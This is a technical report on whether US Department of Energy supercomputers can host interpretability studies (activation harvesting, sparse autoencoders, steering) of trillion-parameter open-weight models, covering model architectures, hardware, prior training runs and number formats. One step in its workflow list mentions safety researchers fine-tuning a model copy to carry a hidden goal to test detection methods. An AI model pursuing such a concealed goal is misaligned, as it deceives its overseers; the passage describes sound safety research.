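# Can US Department of Energy supercomputers run interpretability studies on the largest open-weight models?

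## What do these studies involve, and what are the machines?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. To study a large language model (a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next), researchers record the numbers it computes, search them for patterns, and alter them to see how the output changes. They need the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their flagship models, so researchers elsewhere work on open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded and which anyone with enough hardware can run.

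The largest open-weight models have between one and three trillion parameters. Few universities or non-profit groups own machines that can hold one, but the US Department of Energy (DOE) does. It runs three of the five fastest computers on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers: Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. DOE bought them mainly for simulation, so whether they suit interpretability studies depends on what each step of a study requires.

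### One token's path through a model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers. The length of this list is called the model's hidden width, and it is 7,168 in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Take the token "bank" in "the river bank flooded". At the start its vector is the same as in a sentence about money. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 61 of them according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, here "river". A feed-forward step then transforms the vector without looking at its neighbours. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each computes an output and adds it on:

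new vector = old vector + output of the step

This running total is the residual stream. Somewhere in the middle layers, it normally contains the information that "bank" here means a riverbank. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score for each of the roughly 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one point on this path. Researchers can record activations at any point, but they usually record them from the residual stream because every earlier layer has added its output to it.

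Some of the newest models depart from the simple running total. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a residual stream that holds several parallel vectors for each token. Each layer blends these vectors into a single input of ordinary width, then distributes its output back over all of them. Moonshot AI's larger model, Kimi K3, uses another variation, which the *Kimi K3* model card calls Attention Residuals. A researcher studying DeepSeek's model has to decide whether to save only the blended vector that a layer receives or all the parallel vectors, which take several times the space. Code written for the plain residual stream will probably need changes for either model.

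### Routers and experts

In the older, dense design, the feed-forward step applies all its parameters to every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits this step into many small sub-networks called experts and sends each token through only a few. Kimi K2 Thinking has 384 experts in each MoE layer. Each token goes through eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes all tokens.

A small component called the router chooses the experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run Kimi K3 faster, describes the steps in that model. The router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix with 7,168 rows and 896 columns to get one score per expert, then converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. It adds a correction specific to each expert and picks the 16 experts with the highest sums. It then rescales those experts' scores, without the corrections, to get the weights for combining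 their outputs. Two shared experts also contribute. In the first few layers of DeepSeek's model, a fixed rule instead assigns experts based only on the token's identity, so "bank" goes to the same experts in every sentence.

The design is attractive because developers can add experts, and so capacity, without a matching rise in computation per token, as *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a smaller MoE model, explains. In Kimi K2 Thinking, each expert has about 44 million parameters if it consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, the usual arrangement for its type. At that size, the model's 23,040 experts (384 in each of 60 layers) total about 1.01 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. The model leaves most of these experts unused for any given token, but they must all stay in memory because the next token may need them.

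### Sparse autoencoders

The 7,168 numbers in an activation do not each stand for one recognisable thing. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers, and these combinations overlap.

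A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network meant to undo the overlap. It learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The dictionary entries are called latents, and their number is the SAE's width, which is normally much larger than the hidden width of the model being studied.

Write z for an activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a vector of constants b, and sets anything negative to zero (the ReLU function):

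h = ReLU(zE + b)

Each entry of h states how strongly one latent is present. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from h with a second matrix D, whose rows are the dictionary's directions, and another vector of constants c:

ẑ = hD + c

Training adjusts both matrices to make this loss small:

L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second adds up the entries of h, and the constant α sets how heavily that sum is penalized. Without the second term, the SAE could copy its input perfectly using a mix of latents that mean nothing to a human reader. If α is too high, the SAE uses too few latents and loses information.

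The penalty shrinks the latents that should be active as well as those that should be inactive, a side effect Shu and colleagues call shrinkage bias. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, avoids this by dropping the penalty. It enforces sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries of h and setting the rest to zero.

In a toy example, activations have only two numbers and the SAE has three latents, with the directions (1, 0) for legal language, (0, 1) for Korean and (−0.6, −0.8) for computer code. The encoder uses the same directions and omits the constants.

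- The activation (3, 0.2) gives the raw scores 3, 0.2 and −1.96. The ReLU version keeps the first two, rebuilds the activation exactly and pays a penalty of 3.2α. A TopK version with k = 1 keeps only the first, rebuilds (3, 0), and accepts a squared error of 0.04 for a cleaner answer: this is legal language.
- The activation (−1.2, −1.6) gives −1.2, −1.6 and 2. Only the third latent survives, and twice its direction rebuilds the activation exactly: this is code.

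The first number in the vector contributed to both answers, so nobody could have identified the concept from that number alone. The dictionary separates the two concepts. In a real SAE, the latents initially have no labels, so researchers look at the texts on which a latent is strongest and propose a meaning. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent responded to phrases such as "a generous and gracious man", and the company's researchers labelled it sycophantic praise.

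Anthropic and others first applied SAEs to small language models in 2023. In 2024 Anthropic applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4, which each could do because it owned the model. Google DeepMind's SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 followed the same year. For an outside group that wants to work at the scale of a frontier model, the trillion-parameter open-weight models are the closest available.

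### From text to a tested dictionary

A full study runs through five kinds of work, and they load a computer quite differently.

1. Activation harvesting. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and save the activations from one or more layers. The model only has to read, so it can process each text all at once, an operation known as prefill. The whole model must fit in GPU memory while this goes on. Goodfire, an interpretability company, saved activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for 3 billion tokens, which amounts to tens of terabytes of data, and that harvest is a good yardstick for a serious study.
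2. Training the dictionary. The SAE reads the saved activations in random order and adjusts its two matrices. The language model itself can stay switched off, apart from checks on how well the dictionary's reconstructions work in place of the originals.
3. Testing by steering. A label such as "sycophantic praise" is a guess until someone intervenes. Researchers run the model again, add a latent's direction to the residual stream and watch the output. In the toy case, adding twice the code direction to (3, 0.2) gives (1.8, −1.4), and the question is whether the model starts to write code. The model now generates text one token at a time, known as decode, which uses GPUs far less efficiently than prefill.
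4. Fine-tuning variants of the model. Safety researchers often train a copy to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, and then check whether their methods find it. Training needs memory for gradients and other working values on top of the weights.
5. Keeping the data. The saved activations have to survive long enough for a second dictionary, a corrected analysis or another group's replication.

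Researchers move between the five steps by trial and error. If the third step gives a strange result, they may return to the first with a different layer.

### The largest open-weight models

The memory these jobs need depends on the model's total parameters, while the computation for each token depends mostly on the active parameters, the ones that token passes through. The size of a saved activation depends instead on the model's hidden width multiplied by the number of layers the researchers record.

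| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Hidden width | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 7,168 | summer 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 7,168 | April 2026 (preview) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 7,168 | November 2025 |
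| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | about 40 billion | 78 | 6,144 | August 2026 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | Meta | 405 billion | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | July 2024 |

The Kimi K3 model card cites benchmark scores from as late as 23 July 2026, so the model was probably released that summer. The date for the older Kimi model comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights.

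DeepSeek V4 Pro came out as a preview on 23 April 2026 (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, 2026) and as a general release with 1.65 trillion parameters on 13 August (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, 2026). The general release includes an extra module that drafts tokens ahead of time, which may explain why its parameter count differs from the preview's. The layer count comes from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* and the width from Lockwood's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

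GLM-5.3's total comes from counting the parameters in the published files of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. Z.ai's headline figure for the family is 744 billion. SemiAnalysis points out that Z.ai has stated 40 billion active parameters only for the original GLM-5, so the entry is based on the assumption that later versions kept that design. The date, 25 August, comes from Featherless' *GLM 5.3* (2026) listing.

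Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama, but because of its MoE design, each token passes through only about a quarter as many. One layer's activation is also less than half the size of Llama's. The two Kimi models have the same width, so saving one layer's activations for the same number of tokens would take no more disk space with Kimi K3 than with Kimi K2 Thinking, provided that the researchers save a single vector of that width per token. Kimi K3 does, however, need more memory to run.

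### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

A supercomputer consists of thousands of separate computers, its nodes, on a fast shared network. Each node has its own processors, GPUs and memory, and users request whole nodes for their jobs. The number to look at first is the node's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to the GPUs, because it has to hold the model's weights. Next comes the computing rate in BF16, a format that spends 16 bits on each number and that language models commonly use. (Many of the newest open-weight models use still smaller formats, which not every GPU can process directly.)

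| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,856 | 10,624 | about 11,000 |
| GPUs per node | 4 AMD MI250X, which act as 8 GPUs | 6 Intel Data Center GPU Max | 4 AMD MI300A |
| HBM per node | 512 GB (8 × 64 GB) | 768 GB (6 × 128 GB) | 512 GB (4 × 128 GB), shared with the CPU |
| Peak BF16 rate per node | about 1.5 petaflops | about 5 petaflops | about 3.9 petaflops |
| Network | HPE Slingshot-11 | HPE Slingshot-11 | HPE Slingshot-11 |

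A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. Each node's BF16 rate is the theoretical maximum for one chip multiplied by the number of chips in the node. The maximum per chip is 383 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) for the MI250X, roughly 830 for the Intel GPU and 981 for the MI300A. Real programs reach a fraction of these rates. The number of nodes in El Capitan is an estimate based on the 11.34 million cores reported in IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026), assuming the ranking counts 252 cores for each MI300A.

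The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide* lists 77 cabinets of 128 nodes, or 9,856 nodes in total. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer*, a record at OSTI, DOE's archive of technical reports, lists about 74 cabinets and about 9,400 nodes. The record describes a "representative production configuration", and its figures most likely date from before the laboratory added three cabinets. The user guide is the better source for what a user can request today, but the difference is under 5 per cent, too small to matter for any interpretability study.

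On Aurora, only the 768 GB of GPU memory in each node counts for a model that runs on the GPUs at full speed. Each node also has 128 GB of HBM attached to its CPUs and about 1 TB of ordinary memory. ALCF's *Aurora System Updates* (2025) announced that Argonne's computing facility would reduce the CPU-side memory available to users by 128 GB, without changing the GPU memory. El Capitan's chips instead combine CPU and GPU in one package with a single pool of memory, so the operating system and the user's ordinary data take up part of the 512 GB.

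None of the three machines can hold a trillion-parameter BF16 model on one node, so some of the model's traffic has to travel over links that are slower than a GPU's own memory. On Frontier, a GPU reads its own memory at up to 1.6 TB per second. Its link to the other GPU in the same package runs at 200 GB per second, and its links to the rest of the node run at 50 to 100 GB per second. The node's connection to the network, which all eight GPUs share, has a peak of 100 GB per second.

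### What the TOP500 measures

El Capitan is second on the November 2026 TOP500 list, Frontier is third and Aurora is fourth. LineShine, a Chinese system that entered the list in June, is first, and TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten since then. The list ranks machines by their speed on one benchmark, High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which a machine solves a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Simulations of climate or nuclear explosions need that precision because small rounding errors accumulate over many steps. Language models can run at 16 bits or fewer, and a chip's speed at 64 bits is a poor predictor of its speed at 16.

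Frontier, for example, is about a third faster than Aurora on HPL. It sustains 1.353 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) to Aurora's 1.012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). But Aurora is about 3.5 times faster in BF16, at some 53 exaflops to Frontier's 15, based on the rates above multiplied by the number of nodes. Aurora's Intel GPUs are faster at 16-bit work, relative to their 64-bit speed, than Frontier's older AMD GPUs, which AMD tuned heavily for 64-bit work.

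A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets machines do most of the calculation at lower precision, and this changes the ranking. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) placed Aurora above Frontier on it. LineShine drops from first to fourth. It has no GPUs or other accelerators, and its score is only 3.6 times higher at lower precision, as IT-Online noted in June. HPL-MxP is the more relevant benchmark, but it still tests solving equations on a whole machine at once. An interpretability group would mostly use a small part of the machine, and during steering its GPUs would spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Neither benchmark tests whether a model fits on a node or whether the group's software runs there.

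The list also leaves out most of the world's AI hardware. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) quotes the list's compilers, who cite an estimate that five US cloud companies owned 71 per cent of global AI computing at the end of 2025, much of it in clusters that never enter the ranking. The article also gives figures from the research group Epoch AI for the two largest AI data centres, which together match about 2.1 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs. On peak BF16 rates, with an H100 at about one petaflop, all of Frontier equals some 15,000 H100s and Aurora a little over 50,000. Lux, the new DOE machine for AI, has GPUs two generations newer than Frontier's, but it entered the same November list at only number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

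## Which language models have Frontier and Aurora already trained or served?

Researchers have run language models with hundreds of billions of parameters on both machines, and a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier. Almost all of this work was training, but it is still useful evidence for interpretability. Every training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text much as it does in prefill, and then adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter. A machine that can train a large model can therefore do the main computation of a harvest.

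The studies count each half of a GPU card as one GPU, so a Frontier node has eight and an Aurora node has twelve, known as tiles. Several Frontier studies report a share of peak, which is the speed a program reached divided by the chip's theoretical maximum. For half of one of Frontier's AMD cards, that maximum is 191.5 teraflops. Even ideal programs fall well short of 100 per cent. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) timed a single multiplication of two large matrices, a task that suits GPUs very well, and got 125 teraflops, or 65 per cent.

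### A trillion parameters for ten steps

The largest model was a dense one with a trillion parameters, which Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) ran along with models of 22 billion and 175 billion parameters in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*. They were testing how fast Frontier could train such models and did not fully train any of them. The trillion-parameter model went through ten training steps. The tests lasted a few hours and used about 100 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what full training would need, according to *Frontier could fuel the next generation of AI for open science*, an article from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs Frontier.

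Training a model of this size takes at least 14 TB of memory, so the team split the model in two ways. They cut each layer's matrices into eight slices, one for each GPU in a node. They also divided the 128 layers into 64 groups of two and gave each group its own node. The eight GPUs in a node have to combine their results after every layer, which requires the fast links inside the node. Each node only has to send its group's output vectors to the next node.

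One complete copy of the model thus occupied 64 nodes. Each node is idle until the first tokens reach it. Dash and colleagues limited this idle time by sending in many small batches, one behind another. By their formula, the idle share is roughly the number of groups of layers divided by the number of small batches, here 64 / 1,600, or 4 per cent. A harvest could keep the nodes busy in the same way because it processes billions of tokens, but steering the model with a single prompt would leave all but one group of layers idle at any moment.

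The three models reached 38, 36 and 32 per cent of peak, from smallest to largest. Speed per GPU did not fall when the team went from 1,024 to 3,072 GPUs by running more copies of the trillion-parameter model side by side. Adding copies should be even easier in a harvest, because copies that only read text don't need to communicate at all, while copies in training must keep their parameters in step.

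Many trials crashed during an automated search for good settings for the 175-billion-parameter model, mostly because the GPUs ran out of memory. The researchers also had to port software written for NVIDIA GPUs and use an extra plugin to stabilize communication between nodes. Feiyi Wang, a co-author, called the efficiency "decent but not decent enough" in the OLCF article.

### The models that researchers finished

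Argonne's AuroraGPT project aims to build a series of models for science with 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. *AuroraGPT*, a case study from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, reports one completed model, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The developers started from the design of Meta's Llama 3 and changed the sizes of its inner layers to suit the hardware. They had to fix instability in early runs before starting the long one, and they cut the time to index the training text from about an hour to 2 minutes. The case study doesn't give the finished model's size, the number of GPUs or the speed. ALCF slides from 2025 list an AuroraGPT-7B among the models ALCF offers users, so the finished model probably has about 7 billion parameters.

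*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller account of training on Aurora. The Intel researchers used 256 nodes (3,072 tiles) to train an MoE model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, on 4 trillion tokens. The model averaged 67.0 on nine standard benchmarks. OLMoE, a model of the same design that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on somewhat more text from the same collection, averaged 68.5. The similar scores are reassuring for interpretability, since a serious numerical fault in Aurora's less familiar GPUs and software would probably have made the model much worse.

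Some nodes crashed, while others kept running and produced invalid numbers, which could have spread into the model's parameters. The Intel team checked every GPU's results for such values and kept spare nodes ready so that its software could replace a bad node and restart. A harvest would need a similar check, because a faulty node could otherwise write useless activations to disk for hours. Loading could also hang when all the copies read the model from the file system at the same time, so the team read the file once and sent the parameters to the other nodes over the network.

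University of Maryland researchers used Frontier to train Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes the run, which covered 795 billion tokens on 4,096 GPUs (512 nodes) in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours each. Each GPU averaged 52 to 64 teraflops, or 27 to 33 per cent of peak. The same code reached almost 109 teraflops per GPU on a single node, so running at scale cut the speed by close to half, even after the researchers wrote their own communication code to get around a fault in AMD's interconnect.

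Two earlier attempts had failed because of the model's design. In the first, the model soon predicted the same internal vector for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the repeated passes. The researchers diagnosed the first failure by tracking how strongly the vectors of different tokens correlated, a simple measurement of activations that they made during a training run on Frontier.

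### Downloaded weights on 16 nodes

An interpretability group would start with a model that someone else had trained, so the closest precedent is a study of Llama 3.1 405B by Singh and colleagues. They loaded Meta's published weights onto 128 of Frontier's GPUs (16 nodes) and trained the model further to find out how readily large models memorise text, which is a privacy and copyright risk.

The researchers sorted Wikipedia articles into four sets of 200. They trained each model on the first set once, the second four times and the third six times, and kept the fourth as a control. They then gave the model the beginning of each text and counted it as memorised if the model reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters memorised under 1 per cent of the articles, even after six passes. Llama 3.1 70B memorised 67 per cent. The 405-billion-parameter model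 had already memorised more than 10 per cent of the control articles before the experiment, but it memorised new ones more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers ran the largest model only once, and they think it was slower because they used the same training settings for every size.

The study examined the models' written output but not their activations. However, it loaded a very large open-weight model, trained it further and generated text with it, using a number of nodes that a small research group could realistically request.

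The same researchers also used their software, AxoNN, to test how far training scales. They trained a dense 320-billion-parameter model for ten steps on 32,768 GPUs, more than two fifths of Frontier's total. The run reached 22 per cent of the GPUs' peak performance, against about 40 per cent for smaller models on 512 to 4,096 GPUs. On Frontier, they had to drop Megatron-LM, a widely used NVIDIA training program, because training with it was unstable.

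AxoNN's developers also found that one kind of matrix multiplication ran at 6 per cent of peak, while the others reached 55 per cent. AxoNN now times every multiplication in three equivalent forms during the first batch and keeps the fastest. For the 320-billion-parameter model, this cut the computing time per batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. An SAE consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a group that moves its SAE code to Frontier should time them too, because slow ones could waste most of its node-hours even if the results are correct.

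### Mixture-of-experts models

*X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the overhead of moving tokens between experts, since the dense models provide little. It describes software built to train MoE models on Frontier. The largest test model had 545 billion parameters and closely resembled Kimi K2 Thinking. It had the same number of layers, the same hidden width and the same number of experts chosen per token, but only two thirds as many experts in each layer.

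On 1,024 GPUs, the test model reached 10.4 petaflops, or about 10 teraflops per GPU. That is about 5 per cent of peak, roughly a sixth of the share of peak that Dash and colleagues got from their dense model. The three existing programs that Yuan and colleagues tried for comparison all ran out of memory on the test model.

Communication is a large part of the problem. When the experts are spread over many GPUs, each layer has to send a token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. One vector takes about 14 KB in BF16. If all eight chosen experts are on other GPUs, sending eight copies and receiving eight results at each of 61 layers adds up to about 14 MB per token.

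Yuan and colleagues noticed that much of this traffic is redundant, because existing software sends a separate copy of a token to each of its experts, even though several often sit on the same node. In one configuration, up to 75 per cent of the copies were unnecessary. X-MoE sends one copy to each node and duplicates it there over the faster internal links. In a test on 32 GPUs, this halved the time spent communicating between nodes.

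Beyond 256 GPUs, some exchanges took more than ten times as long as the average. The researchers attribute these delays to traffic between distant parts of the machine and congestion from other users' jobs. A harvest can largely avoid them by running several copies of the model, each on fewer GPUs. A trillion parameters take up about 2 TB in BF16, and 256 of these GPUs have 16 TB of memory in total. A harvest also needs only the forward pass's two exchanges per layer, while training needs four. It may therefore exceed 5 per cent of peak, but that figure is a safer planning assumption than the dense model's 32 per cent.

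Vooturi and colleagues used Aurora to train an MoE model with 220 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 100 billion tokens. They kept each layer's experts within one node and spread the layers over eight nodes. When they went from 384 to 12,288 tiles, each tile kept about 90 per cent of its original speed. They do not report what share of Aurora's peak speed they reached, so their results can't be used to compare its efficiency on MoE models with Frontier's.

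They also found that on Aurora, sending every token to every GPU in a group was faster than sending each token only where it had to go, even though it moved more data. This is probably because Intel's communication library handles the regular pattern better. Hugging Face's standard MoE code was also slow. The team replaced it and part of the training procedure, which sped up training by 35 to 71 per cent, depending on the model.

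### How far the training evidence reaches

The models that resemble today's largest open-weight models in size had very little training on these machines.

| Study | Machine | Model | GPUs or tiles | Share of peak | Extent of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 1 trillion, dense | up to 3,072 | 32% | 10 steps |
| Yuan and colleagues | Frontier | 545 billion, MoE | 1,024 | about 5% | speed test |
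| Singh and colleagues | Frontier | Llama 3.1 405B, dense | 128 | – | 100 further steps |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier | 320 billion, dense | 32,768 | 22% | 10 steps |
| Vooturi and colleagues | Aurora | 220 billion, MoE | up to 12,288 | – | 100 billion tokens |
| Vooturi and colleagues | Aurora | 7 billion, MoE | 3,072 | – | 4 trillion tokens |
| ALCF | Aurora | AuroraGPT, probably 7 billion | – | – | 2 trillion tokens |
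| *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* | Frontier | Huginn, 3.5 billion | 4,096 | 27–33% | 795 billion tokens |

For harvesting activations, the short runs matter almost as much as the long ones, because a forward pass takes the same compute whether or not the model has learned anything. Some of the runs also held the data a harvest needs in memory. To save space, Dash and colleagues used activation checkpointing, which typically stores the vectors entering each layer (the residual stream, in a standard model) and recomputes everything else when the backward pass needs it.

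Interpretability researchers would still need to extract the activation vectors. They normally do this with hooks, small functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes and can copy or change its output. None of these studies was designed to save activations to disk or steer a model, so they don't show how hooks behave when a layer is split into eight pieces or how much hooks slow the model down.

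The training runs also used 16-bit arithmetic, sometimes combined with 32-bit values, rather than the smaller formats many newer open-weight models use. No run in the table used a trillion-parameter MoE model or tested how fast one generates text. Harvesting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking is therefore a moderate step beyond what Frontier has done, and steering it is a bigger one.

### Inference services that return text

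ALCF also operates an inference service, which lets researchers send requests to models that are already running. ALCF's slides listed 31 models on the service in November 2025 (ALCF, 2025). By August 2026, the list included Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters), and smaller models from Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI (ALCF, 2026).

Reports disagree about whether Argonne's AI inference service runs on Aurora. Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) described the service as using Aurora. But ALCF's *AI Inference* page lists only dedicated systems, which are Sophia, a cluster of NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and Metis, a machine with SambaNova chips. Two more NVIDIA systems, Minerva and Tara, are due to join them. The facility's annual report also describes these machines as working alongside Aurora. ALCF is the better authority on its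 own hardware, so the service is poor evidence that Aurora can run a model of 405 billion or 675 billion parameters for users.

The service's published speeds cover many models together. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software behind the service, reports that researchers can generate billions of tokens a day with it. One billion a day is about 11,600 a second across all models and users, so any single large model could be far slower. In one evaluation described in the annual report, researchers sent more than 50,000 requests to 15 models and finished about 40 per cent sooner than when they set up the models by hand.

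The service can't be used for harvesting or steering. Administrators configure and start the models on Sophia with a program called vLLM, and ALCF's documentation lists four ways for users to reach them: chat, text completion, embeddings and batches of requests. None of the four lets a user attach a hook. An embedding is a vector, but it normally summarizes a whole passage and doesn't come from a layer the user chooses. Metis is even more limited, and ALCF's instructions for it list two chat models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. The OLCF service at Oak Ridge also answers chat requests, with gpt-oss-120b and some smaller models.

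An interpretability group could still use such a service to label latents. Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model propose the labels. If an SAE has 100,000 latents and the labelling model reads 2,000 tokens of examples for each, it reads 200 million tokens in total. This work suits batch requests and needs no access to activations. The group would first have to qualify to use the service. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) describes the users as scientists affiliated with DOE's laboratories or its Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science.

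### Interpretability research with a DOE laboratory

At least one scientist at a DOE laboratory has published this kind of interpretability work, though on small models. Harshitha Menon of Lawrence Livermore co-wrote *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability* with Rahman and Guha, as a poster for SC25, the 2025 edition of a large annual supercomputing conference. It examines how Llama-3 8B and CodeGemma 7B handle code for parallel computers.

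The first experiment used an SAE on layer 27 of Llama-3 8B. Without the SAE, the model correctly filled in the missing piece in 112 of 126 code snippets. With the SAE in place, it got 107 right. Switching off a group of latents that were often active during the task lowered the score to 97, while switching off a random group lowered it to 106. The chosen latents seem to matter for the task, but the difference between the two groups is only nine snippets.

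The second experiment used a form of steering on Llama-3 8B, which had to decide whether a program contained a data race, a bug in which parallel parts of a program interfere with each other. Without examples in its prompt, the model correctly cleared only 49 of 131 race-free programs. With eight worked examples, it cleared 103. The researchers averaged the activations from prompts with examples and added the result to the model's activations on a prompt without any. This raised the number cleared from 49 to 75, while the model's score on faulty programs fell from 100 to 97. Adding random noise instead reduced the number cleared to 33.

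In a third experiment, researchers steered CodeGemma 7B towards a chosen style or programming language. The model wrote Python in about 98 per cent of cases when steered towards Python, and parallel code in 83 per cent when steered towards parallel code.

The poster does not name the hardware. Llama-3 8B needs about 16 GB in BF16, a quarter of the memory on one of Frontier's half-cards, so the experiments did not require a supercomputer. Kimi K2 Thinking is about 125 times as large, so a group repeating the experiments on it would first have to work out how to run them on a model split across several nodes, which this study did not need to do.

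## Do the largest open-weight models fit, given the number formats the GPUs support?

The number of nodes a model occupies depends on how many bits each parameter takes. The newest open-weight models store most of their parameters in about four bits each, and the GPUs in Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan probably lack circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic. The models can still run on these GPUs, but they need more memory or an extra unpacking step, and their activations may change slightly.

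### Range, precision and memory

A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps within it.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Steps between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 128 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
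| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. FP4 uses them for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, while INT4 uses them for the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Neither set could represent a model's weights directly, so developers divide the weights into small groups and store one scale for each group.

For example, with a scale of 0.01, INT4 stores a group of weights 0.031, −0.012, 0.070 and 0.004 as 3, −1, 7 and 0. The GPU later multiplies these by the scale to get 0.03, −0.01, 0.07 and 0. This rounding is called quantization. The scales also take space. In MXFP4, a common type of FP4, 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average.

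### The formats of the released weights

Moonshot AI says Kimi K2 Thinking has INT4 weights in its MoE layers. The quantization covers only weights, so the model still multiplies them by 16-bit activations. Moonshot AI chose MXFP4 weights for Kimi K3, which also rounds its activations to MXFP8, an 8-bit format, before multiplying. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro* page lists FP4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro's experts and FP8 for its other parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, the oldest of the large models, was released with 16-bit weights.

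The developers of the three MoE models used quantization-aware training rather than simply rounding a finished model. In the later stages of this training, the model computes with rounded weights and so learns to work with them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a procedure in which the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the expert weights. At each step, the software rounds this copy to FP4, expands the result to FP8 for the calculation, and applies the weight updates to the master copy.

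This matters for interpretability because the 4-bit weights are the model people use, not a rough copy of it. Moonshot AI reports all its benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking at INT4. Expanding those weights to 16 bits produces a larger file containing the same model and doesn't recover any detail lost in rounding.

### What the three GPUs compute in hardware

The matrix units in Frontier's MI250X handle 8-bit integers and floating-point numbers of 16, 32 and 64 bits, but not FP8 or FP4, according to AMD's *Data types and precision support*. El Capitan's MI300A adds FP8 but not FP4, and the newer AMD GPUs in Lux support both. Aurora's Intel GPUs have matrix units for BF16, FP16 and INT8. These GPUs almost certainly lack FP8 and FP4, which were not yet common when Intel designed them, but a group should confirm this with Argonne before relying on it.

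El Capitan's FP8 format, which AMD calls FNUZ, also differs from the standard one. AMD notes that NVIDIA's H100 uses a different format. FNUZ has a different exponent offset, so the same eight bits represent half as much. The bits for 448 in the standard format mean 224 in AMD's, and the bits for negative zero mean "not a number". A program that read standard FP8 weights without converting them would halve nearly every weight and could fill its output with invalid values.

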